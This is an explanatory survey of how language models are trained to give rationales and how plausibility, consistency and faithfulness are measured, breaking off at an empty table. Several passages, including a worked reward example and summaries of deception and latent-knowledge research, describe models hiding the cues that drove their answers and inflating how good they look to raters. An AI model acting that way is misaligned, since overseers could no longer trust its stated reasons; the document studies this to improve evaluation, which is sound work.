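# Training language models to give coherent rationales: effects on the consistency of their decisions and the faithfulness of their explanations

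## Rationales, decisions and the terms used to judge them

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. People increasingly use these models to support decisions, such as whether a news claim is true or which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. A model can give its decision alone or with a *rationale*, which is text that gives reasons for the decision. Researchers also call this a "self-explanation" or "natural language explanation", and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" and "rationale" interchangeably.

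Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI*, an early large collection of rationales. They started from an existing dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and paid crowd workers to explain why each label was right. In one pair labelled "contradiction", an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Models trained on these examples learned to produce a label and a sentence of justification together.

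### Reasons before the decision and reasons after it

A model can explain its decision after making it or before, and Camburu and colleagues built both kinds. In the first design, a classifier picked the label and another component wrote an explanation for it. In the second, one network wrote the explanation, and a separate network picked the label from that explanation without access to the original sentences. Explaining first lowered label accuracy from 84.0% to 81.6%, but raised the share of explanations that the researchers judged correct in a hand-graded sample from 35% to about 50%. A correct explanation here is one that makes a good argument for the label. An explanation can meet this standard without describing how the network reached the label, and most of the terms below exist to distinguish these two properties.

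The explain-first order is now commonly called *chain of thought*, reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) formalises it so that, unlike in the 2018 design, the answer depends on both the input and the reasoning. The model still has the whole question as input when it answers, and nothing in the set-up forces it to use the reasoning it has just written. A rationale written after the decision cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe the decision accurately.

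### An invented case

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen invoices. The model flags one supplier's invoice for an analyst and gives as its reason that the amount is out of line with the contract. In fact, the model would not have flagged the same invoice if the supplier had been in another country.

*Plausibility* is how convincing and reasonable a rationale seems to a reader. The analyst would almost certainly accept a mismatch with the contract as a good reason to hold the invoice, since analysts look for this sort of problem.

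*Coherence*, one component of plausibility, is the extent to which the parts of a rationale fit together and follow from one another. If the model had added that the contract caps the fee at €10,000 and that this invoice, at €9,000, exceeds the cap, the analyst would notice the contradiction at once. But a rationale can be coherent and still unconvincing, as a carefully reasoned case for distrusting every invoice that arrives on a Tuesday could be.

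*Rationale–decision agreement* concerns the link between the reason and the verdict. Does the stated reason speak for flagging the invoice, or would it serve just as well for paying it? In the invoice case the reason does favour flagging. This sounds like a low bar, yet models miss it. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4 justified the verdict that a hotel review was genuine, and also the verdict that it was fake, by pointing to the same heavy use of positive language. A reason that fits both verdicts explains neither. There are blunter failures too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) covers models that judge whether a program meets its written requirements and then justify the judgement. A second model, GPT-4o, sorted the justifications into those that fitted the verdict, those that contradicted it and those too vague to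 tell. On one set of problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 60 contradictory or vague justifications, and 89 when a longer prompt also asked it to propose a repair. (These counts are only as good as GPT-4o's sorting.)

*Decision consistency* is whether the model decides the same way on inputs that differ only in irrelevant respects. For example, a consistent model that flags an invoice will flag it again if the analyst reorders the line items or rewords the covering note. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, similarly define consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. Someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant, and this can be difficult. A verdict that changes with the supplier's country is inconsistent if company policy is to ignore the country, but it may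 be what the company wants if sanctions law makes the country matter.

*Explanation stability* is the corresponding property of the model's reasons. The explanation can change even when the decision doesn't. For example, the model might flag both versions of the invoice but cite the amount the first time and a missing order number the second.

*Faithfulness*, finally, is whether the rationale reflects what produced the decision. The rationale for flagging this invoice is unfaithful because it cites the amount and omits the country, which is what led the model to flag it. The rationale stays unfaithful even if the amount really is too high, and regardless of whether the country ought to count.

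So the invoice rationale is plausible, coherent and in agreement with the decision. It could also be steady: a model that always counts a supplier's country against it, and always cites the amount, would score well on both kinds of steadiness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) put 150 medical exam questions to six models, ten times each. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same answer in about nine runs out of ten, with closely similar reasoning text. Yet when the researchers deleted a clinical concept that the model had cited, its answer changed only about one time in eight. This does not prove that the cited concepts played no part, because a model may have several sufficient grounds for an answer and still give that answer when one is removed. But it is good evidence that steadiness and faithfulness need to be measured separately.

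The word "consistency" causes much confusion in this literature because it has different meanings. Elazar and colleagues use it to mean that a model's answers agree when a prompt is reworded, while Zhao and Daumé use it to mean that a single explanation fits a single answer. A model could improve greatly in one sense without improving in the other.

### Two senses of faithfulness

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A rationale has *explanatory* faithfulness if it names the factors that drove the decision. It has *causal* faithfulness if the decision depends on the rationale, so that a different rationale would have led to a different decision. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful.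 A rationale that comes afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness.

To check the explanatory sense in the invoice case, the analyst would use a *counterfactual test*, changing only the country and seeing whether the flag disappears and whether the rationale mentions the country. To check the causal sense, the analyst would leave the invoice alone, edit the model's reasoning to read "the amount matches the contract", and have the model finish from there. If the model still flags the invoice, its decision did not depend on the reasoning.

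Either explanatory faithfulness or causal dependence can occur without the other. Suppose that the model flags the invoice first and then writes, accurately, that the supplier's country was the reason. The explanation is faithful, but the decision did not depend on it. Now suppose that the country inclines the model to write "the amount is out of line", and that this sentence then leads it to flag the invoice. The decision depends on the rationale, so editing the rationale would change the decision, but the rationale never mentions the country. An auditor who tested only for causal dependence would miss this omission.

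Siegel and colleagues give further reasons to measure causal dependence and explanatory faithfulness separately. A capable model may not need written reasoning for an easy task, in which case causal dependence will be low whatever the text contains. A model might also depend on its reasoning text but use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Explanatory faithfulness also depends on what a rationale omits, since a useful one must leave out what did not matter to the decision. If a model copied the entire invoice into its rationale, it would always mention the country, but the analyst could not tell which details mattered.

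Papers do not use these names consistently. For example, Bolla and colleagues compute their "Causal Faithfulness Score" by deleting concepts from the question, so it measures faithfulness in the explanatory sense.

### Where the contrast between plausibility and faithfulness comes from

Researchers used the words "plausibility" and "faithfulness" before 2020, often loosely. The usual reference for the contrast is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper written when many explanations of language systems were heat-maps over the input words. Jacovi and Goldberg defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They criticized many papers for evaluating one while appearing to claim the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant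 will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

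Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it misdescribes the model. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The invoice model's rationales, for example, might be quite accurate for suppliers from most countries. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many existing tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. This assumption makes explanation stability a necessary condition of faithfulness, because an explanation that changes between near-identical cases must then be unfaithful. The assumption is open to doubt, since a model could reach the same verdict on two similar invoices through different reasoning, and faithful explanations would then differ too.

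*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies the contrast to large language models that explain themselves in fluent prose. Its central example resembles the invoice example. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician, but the prediction actually depends on something like the number of days since the last appointment. The paper also acknowledges that a plausible explanation is sometimes what the user needs. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, not an account of how the network retrieved the number.

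Agarwal and colleagues also argued that training favours plausibility and may work against faithfulness, because models learn from human text and then from human ratings, and raters reward answers that seem coherent to them. They illustrated this with outputs from GPT-3.5 but did not compare models trained with and without such rewards, so the claim was a reasonable conjecture. The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" have since become standard. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises its discussion of evaluation around them, and Sun adds a third property, utility, for whether an explanation helps its reader do something better.

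### How developers train models to write rationales

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is training by imitation. Developers collect examples, each with an input, a rationale and a decision, and adjust the model to make the text of the examples more probable. What the model learns depends on who wrote the examples and why. Camburu and colleagues' crowd workers saw the correct label before writing, so they were defending a label that someone else had supplied. A model that imitates them learns how people defend a label, but the examples contain no information about what drives the model's own choice. Developers also filter their examples. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes a filter based on how the reasoning text reads, which removes text with poor formatting, too much repetition or unwanted switches of language.

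In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which ones they prefer. If the outputs contain rationales, the scores can reflect readers' impressions of the rationales. For problems with checkable answers, developers can skip the reward model and score only the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this method "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer. An invoice model trained this way would earn the same reward for a correct flag whether its reasoning cited the amount or the country.

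*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one dispreferred. Training shifts probability towards the preferred output and away from the other, relative to a fixed copy of the original model, and needs no separate reward model. The preferences can come from people or from an automatic score. Zhao and Daumé had a model write many explanations for the same verdict on the same review, ranked them with a formula for how strongly each supported the verdict, and paired explanations from the top of the ranking with ones from the bottom.

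*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's outputs with one another. The model writes several outputs for the same input, each output gets a score, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. If the invoice model writes four rationales that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The further a score is from the average, the stronger the effect. GRPO does not need the additional model that proximal policy optimization, an older method, trains to estimate the baseline.

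GRPO does not specify where the scores come from. They could measure how clear a panel of readers would find each rationale. Cheah and colleagues instead insert a word or phrase into the input, then reward a rationale for mentioning the insertion if it changed the decision and for omitting it if it did not. GRPO would change the invoice model's rationales in quite different ways depending on which of these scores it used.

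Developers usually use several of these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, describes SFT on long reasoning texts, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Mistral models went through SFT, then GRPO, then a further round of preference training. When a finished model gives an unfaithful rationale, it is therefore hard to tell which stage caused it. To find out, researchers have to vary one stage and hold the others fixed.

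## What theory says about rewarding explanations

What a score can teach a model depends on the information that goes into it. Cheah and colleagues supply a useful notation. A model receives an input X and produces a decision Y and an explanation Z:

Y = f(X, U)

Z = g(X, Y, U′)

U and U′ are hidden factors, such as the model's learned tendencies and the randomness in how it generates text. In the invoice case, the supplier's country is part of X, and the model's tendency to count that country against the supplier is part of U. The rationale is faithful if Z reflects how f arrived at Y. The second equation doesn't guarantee this, because U′ can include what the model has learned about what a good reason for flagging an invoice sounds like.

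### Rewards that depend only on the text

Suppose the reward is any function R(X, Y, Z) of the input, decision and explanation, such as a rating from a panel of accountants or a formula for coherence. One model flags invoices that exceed the contract price, and another flags invoices from a particular country. Both write "the amount is out of line with the contract" whenever they flag an invoice. If the overpriced invoices in the training data are exactly the ones from that country, the two models produce the same Y and Z for every X in that data. R then gives them the same score, so training does not favor the first model, even though only its rationales are faithful.

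More varied data would separate these two models, since the second would wrongly flag some correctly priced invoices and lose points. But this helps only when the hidden cause leads to mistakes, because a reward for correctness favours a hidden cause that leads to correct answers, as a leaked answer key does.

The argument applies to rewards that score one response at a time. A reward that compares responses to altered versions of an input can carry information about causes, because two systems can behave identically in normal use but differently when someone intervenes. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) contains a small example that can be adapted to chain of thought. Suppose a model's reasoning contains "mismatch" half the time, the model flags half the invoices, and the verdict matches the reasoning in 90% of cases. The records would look the same whether the reasoning causes the verdict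 or the model decides first and writes reasoning to fit. But if someone edits the reasoning to contain "mismatch" every time, the model will flag 90% of invoices if the reasoning causes the verdict, and still 50% if the model decides first.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this requirement more generally, saying that an explanation must be tested against something it cannot influence. A reward based only on the text fails this requirement because the model writes all the evidence about its own reasons.

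### A worked example

A reward based only on the text of an explanation can also discourage faithful explanations. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found that a reward model gave correct answers lower scores when the reasoning acknowledged a forbidden source of help.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and mentioning a forbidden cue in the rationale loses 0.5. The model gets 60% of questions right without the cue and 90% right with it. On average, it earns 0.60 points per question if it ignores the cue, 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 if it uses the cue and mentions it, and 0.90 if it uses the cue without mentioning it. The last two columns show what happens if the reward detects every use of the cue.

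| What the model does | Text-only reward | Any use costs 0.5 | Only unmentioned use costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uses it and mentions it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Uses it and omits it | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the text-only reward, omitting the cue scores higher than mentioning it if mentioning it carries any penalty. With no penalty, both would score 0.90, and the reward would not favour faithful explanations. Detecting use of the cue changes the ranking, and the best strategy then depends on what the developer penalises. If any use carries a penalty of 0.5, the best strategy is to ignore the cue, though a model that uses it anyway gains nothing by mentioning it. If the penalty applies only to unmentioned use, the best strategy is to use the cue and mention it.

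Real detectors miss some cases in which a model uses the cue without mentioning it. Ferreira and colleagues propose running the question again without the cue and telling the reward model whether the answer changed. If the cue's only effect is to turn wrong answers into right ones, the answer changes on 30% of questions. A penalty of 0.5 on those questions lowers the score for using the cue without mentioning it from 0.90 to 0.75, which is still higher than the score for ignoring the cue. Ignoring the cue scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 1 point, the full value of a correct answer.

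On most of the other questions the model would have been right anyway, so the check doesn't show whether it used the cue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of this problem. Two internal components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off one component changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would miss both. But switching only one on while the input is off turns on the output, which shows that this component is sufficient. The equivalent test for the invoice model is to take an invoice it would pay, change only the country, and see whether the model flags it.

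Cheah and colleagues base a reward on inserted words, which removes the need to identify the hidden factors. In their example, the prompt is that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The added word is the only controlled difference, so it accounts for the change. Training on this reward raised the faithfulness scores of two small models, but the reward contains no information about why a model gave its original answer.

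Rewards of this type have other gaps. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that current measures do not check whether the true cause of a decision influenced the computation that wrote the explanation. A model could learn that words like "secretly" usually matter, and mention them without drawing on any information about its own decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) suggests that a model rewarded for depending on its reasoning text can raise the reward by learning to depend on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content.

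The ambiguity also remains when researchers look inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a small network on a simple logical function and found many different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, as well as several valid interpretations of any one circuit. Sun therefore treats faithfulness labels as relative to the task and intervention used to produce them.

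### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person compares two records, forms beliefs about the events behind each, and tends to prefer the record whose events seem better. Training on these preferences teaches a system to maximise how good events look to that person. Suppose the events fully determine the record, and no policy is best both in fact and in appearance. The trained policy must then have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better than the truly best policy, and the person overestimates it more. In "overjustification", it gives up real value so that the person underestimates it less, as an agent might by filling a log with detail that nobody wants.

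The toy example is a case of deceptive inflation if the developer counts any use of the cue as a loss of 0.5. Using the cue without mentioning it then appears to be worth 0.90 but is worth only 0.40, while ignoring the cue is worth 0.60, as it appears to be. Lang and colleagues discuss hidden events such as suppressed error messages, and this example treats the cause of a decision as another hidden event. They also showed that knowing exactly what people cannot see may not be enough to correct the reward. If a successful software installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, people's comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases, no matter how many comparisons they make.

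The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts what a camera will show has information about tampering that the footage does not reveal, and developers want to train it to report the tampering. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the worry that training will instead produce a "human simulator", which gives whatever answer a person would infer from the footage. If a thief steals a diamond and hacks the camera to show it in place, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. One proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward answers that are sensitive to what is actually happening, much as a counterfactual reward does for rationales.

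### Consistency and faithfulness are independent

A reward that cannot target faithfulness might still improve consistency, but improving consistency does not necessarily improve faithfulness. A model that flags every invoice is perfectly consistent, because no change to the input can alter its decisions. If its rationales cited the amount, the date or a missing signature, they would be unfaithful, since the model would have flagged the invoice regardless. If it instead wrote "I flag every invoice", its explanation would be faithful and its decisions would be just as consistent.

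Some formal measures would not detect the difference, including two used in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). "Consistency" is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same decision. "Sufficiency" is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if the model explains that decision differently. For example, if a model labels a photo "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to a second photo with a zebra, even if it explains the second label by pointing to a baobab tree. The model that flags everything scores a perfect 1 on both measures, whatever explanations it gives.

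Faithful explanations don't guarantee consistent decisions either. Suppose a model flags an invoice whenever the first line item is a delivery charge, and its rationales report this accurately. Reordering the items can change the decision, even though every rationale is true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about randomness. If a model answers the same question differently each time, nobody can predict it perfectly, however faithfully it explains each answer.

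### How rationales could make decisions steadier

These constructions leave open whether training improves both properties together in practice. When the model writes the rationale first, the equations become Z = g(X, U′) for the rationale and Y = f(X, Z, U) for the decision. The rationale can then influence the decision, so a reward that improves the reasoning may improve the decisions too. But Y still depends directly on X and U, so the model can ignore the rationale when it decides.

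A rationale may also state a general rule. Sherwin, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, describes how modern judges make law for future cases when they explain their decisions. Similarly, "this invoice exceeds the contract cap, so I flagged it" implies that every other invoice over its cap should be flagged too. Dasgupta and colleagues define sufficiency, which measures how well a model's decisions follow such rules. They also showed that observers cannot verify sufficiency from examples if there are too many distinct explanations. This is a problem for free-form rationales, which rarely repeat.

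There is evidence that a model's rationales carry information about its other decisions. Mayne and colleagues asked predictor models to guess how another model would answer a question, given that model's answer to a similar one. Across 18 models, adding the explanation of the first answer cut the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. But models also break the rules they state. In a dilemma where doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 did nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Higher courts can hold a judge to an earlier ruling, but a model answering a new prompt usually can't see the rule it stated before.

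Rewarding agreement between rationale and decision offers a more modest benefit. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith treat an association between the two as necessary for faithful explanation, and Zhao and Daumé justify measuring agreement in a similar way. A rationale for paying an invoice can hardly explain why the model flagged it. Rewarding agreement should therefore remove some unfaithful rationales, but not those that support the decision with a false reason. It could also penalise faithful explanations of bad decisions. If a model flagged invoices because their numbers ended in 7, a rationale giving that reason would score poorly, because few readers would accept it as grounds for flagging anything.

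### When coherence would produce consistency

More coherent rationales would make decisions consistent under two conditions. First, the decision Y must depend only on the rationale's meaning Z, so that Y = h(Z), and not directly on the input or hidden factors. Second, the model must give the same reasons for inputs that differ only in irrelevant respects. Because their rationales mean the same thing, those inputs then lead to the same decision.

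Coherence helps with the step from rationale to decision, because a coherent text ends in a verdict that its reasons support, but it does not help with the step from input to rationale. Suppose a model gives the same reason for two equivalent invoices 90% of the time and reaches the verdict its reason supports 95% of the time, with errors in the second step independent of each other. When the reasons match, the decisions match if the model follows its reason both times or neither time, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Pairs with matching reasons contribute 0.9 × 0.905, or about 81 percentage points, to consistency. Eliminating the errors would raise this to 90. The remaining pairs would then agree only if their two different reasons favoured the same verdict.

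A developer could enforce Y = h(Z) by hiding the input from the part of the system that decides, as Camburu and colleagues did in their explain-first design. Hidden factors could still affect the choice of reasons. Two invoices that differ only in the supplier's country may then get different rationales and different decisions, even though both rationales are coherent. To reward stable reasons, the developer has to compare responses across inputs.

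### Credit for explaining, and explanations to act on

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses language models that explain human choices, such as why someone refused a gamble. Wang argues that a model deserves credit for predicting decisions if its predictions are accurate, and for generating rationales if its accounts are plausible, but that credit for explaining a decision requires evidence that the account tracks what produced it. Wang says researchers should specify what the account is supposed to track, rule out weaker systems that could pass the same test, choose evidence suited to the target, and limit the claim to the setting they tested. For instance, a model might attribute the refusal to loss aversion, but a system that merely writes persuasive rationales could do the same. Researchers could test the account by changing the reference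 point that separates gains from losses and seeing whether people's choices shift as the account implies.

Wang treats faithfulness to a model's own computation as a separate question, but the standard applies well there too. In the toy example, a model that ignores the cue and a model that uses it without mentioning it can write identical rationales for the same correct answer. Both earn credit for generating a rationale, and removing the cue helps show whether either deserves more. Such tests are easier to run on models than on people, because a researcher can run a model again without it remembering the first run. The standard is less helpful for deciding how much evidence is enough, because Wang deliberately sets no thresholds. If several incompatible explanations can pass strict causal tests, researchers can credit an explanation only relative to the rivals they have compared it with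 and the interventions they have tried.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that evaluation should also cover whether self-explanations help people make informed decisions and act effectively. A doctor, for example, could use a model's rationale as a set of arguments for and against each diagnosis, without taking it as an account of how the model works. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim if both are meant generally.

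Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what the reader will do with it. A doctor who reads that a blood test supports a diagnosis can look up the test and judge the argument. The argument has to be sound, but how the model came to write it hardly matters. A supplier who reads that an invoice is out of line with the contract needs to know why the model actually flagged it. If the supplier corrects the amount and the model flags the invoice again because of the country, the explanation was useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want rationales to support auditing, debugging and challenges to automated decisions, which require faithfulness for the same reason.

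Herrewijnen and colleagues do not test their proposal empirically, but the supplier's case suggests that a reward for actionability should measure what happens after the supplier follows the explanation and resubmits the invoice. That would include a counterfactual test, whereas measuring only whether the supplier found the explanation helpful would be another text-only reward.

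## Tests of whether decisions and explanations stay stable

Researchers use perturbation tests to measure the consistency of a model's decisions and the stability of its explanations. They take a set of cases and make a change to each that should not matter, such as rewording a text, reordering its parts or adding irrelevant data. They then run the model on both versions of each case and compare the decisions and the reasons it gives. For the invoice model, they might reword the covering note, shuffle the line items or add a page footer.

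The result of a stability test means little unless the change to the input really is irrelevant. For example, "payment is due within 30 days" and "payment is due within a month" set different deadlines in February. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase benchmark questions and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked the same thing, and a separate classifier checked that the two versions implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

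Even a few bad paraphrases can distort the results for strong models. Paraphrasing changed GPT-4.1-mini's answers on 2.7% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase, this fell to 1.4%, while the weaker GPT-3.5 stayed at about 13%. So perhaps half of the stronger model's apparent instability came from paraphrases that had altered the question.

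A model can also answer the same text differently on two runs, because text generation normally involves random choices. Faghih and colleagues switched this randomness off. A tester who can't do so should run each unchanged input twice and use how often the answer changes as a baseline.

Testers can reword the instructions instead of the case. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to label job tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under each of three rewordings of the instructions, 84% to 89% of the labels for 1,000 tasks stayed the same. On a finer scale of exposure levels, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level, so a model's measured stability depends partly on how the tester records its decisions.

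### Flip rates and mismatch rates

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the decision differs between two versions. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings, A and B:

| | Right in wording B | Wrong in wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in wording A | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong in wording A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% in both wordings, but 15 of the 100 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 30%. That is almost as high as the 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) expected if the model's mistakes in the two wordings were independent.

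Accuracy limits how many answers can flip. If a model makes 20 mistakes on each of two wordings of a test, at most 40 of its answers can differ between them. If it makes 5 on each, at most 10 can. More accurate models therefore tend to have lower flip rates, and a comparison between models should report both accuracy and flip rate.

When there are many paraphrases of each question, Faghih and colleagues take the model's most common result across them. Their *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from this majority result. They use "flip rate" for narrower measures, such as the share of originally correct answers that the majority result gets wrong. If wording B in the table were the majority result, the mismatch rate would be 30%, the flip rate from right to wrong would be 15/80, or 19%, and the flip rate from wrong to right would be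 15/20, or 75%. Readers need to check which denominator a paper uses for its "flip rate".

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points under paraphrasing, but individual answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority, yet its mismatch rate was 13.9%. About 4% of all questions went from right to not right, and about 4% went the other way. In the remaining mismatches, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

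A stricter measure is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording but only 58.5% in every wording. It answered 85.7% correctly in at least one wording, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. That interpretation is reasonable for open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, but not for yes-or-no decisions, where a model that guessed at random on each of eight wordings would be right at least once 99.6% of the time.

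Low mismatch rates can be just as misleading. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest rate on SimpleQA, 1.8%, but it declined to answer 97% of the questions and got 0.4% right.

### Longer reasoning and steadier answers

Faghih and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen 3, a family of open models, with and without long reasoning before the answer. The table gives the mismatch rate in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

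| Size | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
| 1.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 | 21.8 → 13.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| 8 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| 14 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 | 16.3 → 19.2 |
| 32 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

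Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every model size on three of the datasets, but raised it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. Changes in accuracy seem to explain much of this. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original MATH-500 problems from 81% to 100%, which left few ways for its answers to flip. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose only from 20% to 21%, and its mismatch rate barely fell.

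On SimpleQA, no Qwen 3 model got more than 5% right with or without reasoning, so nearly all the mismatches were switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer. The smallest model declined 90% of the questions when it answered directly. With reasoning, it attempted about 62%, almost always wrongly, and its mismatch rate tripled. Based on the table, reasoning seems to make decisions steadier mostly where it also helps the model find the right answer.

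The comparison is limited because the runs with reasoning cover fewer questions (262 against 382 for the 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA) and the MATH-500 sample is so small that a mismatch rate of 2.1% amounts to three problems. It also compares models with reasoning switched on and off, which is different from training a model to reason more coherently.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made a similar comparison on moral verdicts. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged 100 scenarios three times each in an "instant" and a "thinking" mode. Only ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of these pairs in both modes, and Madur concluded that the models are robust to paraphrase. Ten pairs can't support much of a conclusion, because a model that gives different verdicts on a quarter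 of all pairs would still match on all ten about 6% of the time.

In another ten scenarios, Madur varied details such as nationality, race or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of them in instant mode and one in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one, and the other two models stayed at one. These results are encouraging, but two of the three models that improved did so by only one scenario.

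Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological. Switching from instant to thinking mode changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the framework on 9% to 19%. This suggests that reasons are less stable than decisions, but models had six frameworks to choose from and only two verdicts. When a model repeated scenarios in the same mode, the framework varied on 4 to 22 of them and the verdict on 0 to 7, so some of the gap would have appeared without any change of mode.

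### Scoring the stability of reasons

Two decisions either match or they don't, but two explanations can match to different degrees. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, combine four scores that are typical of the field:

- Semantic similarity counts how often each word occurs in each text and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. It is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the texts share no words.
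- Keyword stability divides the number of keywords that the texts share by the number that appear in either.
- Structural consistency uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of words.
- Length stability is 1 minus the difference in length divided by the longer length.

Suppose the invoice model's original reason is "The amount is above the contract cap." Three of these scores, worked out by hand for possible second explanations, show the trouble:

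| Second explanation | Semantic | Keyword | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
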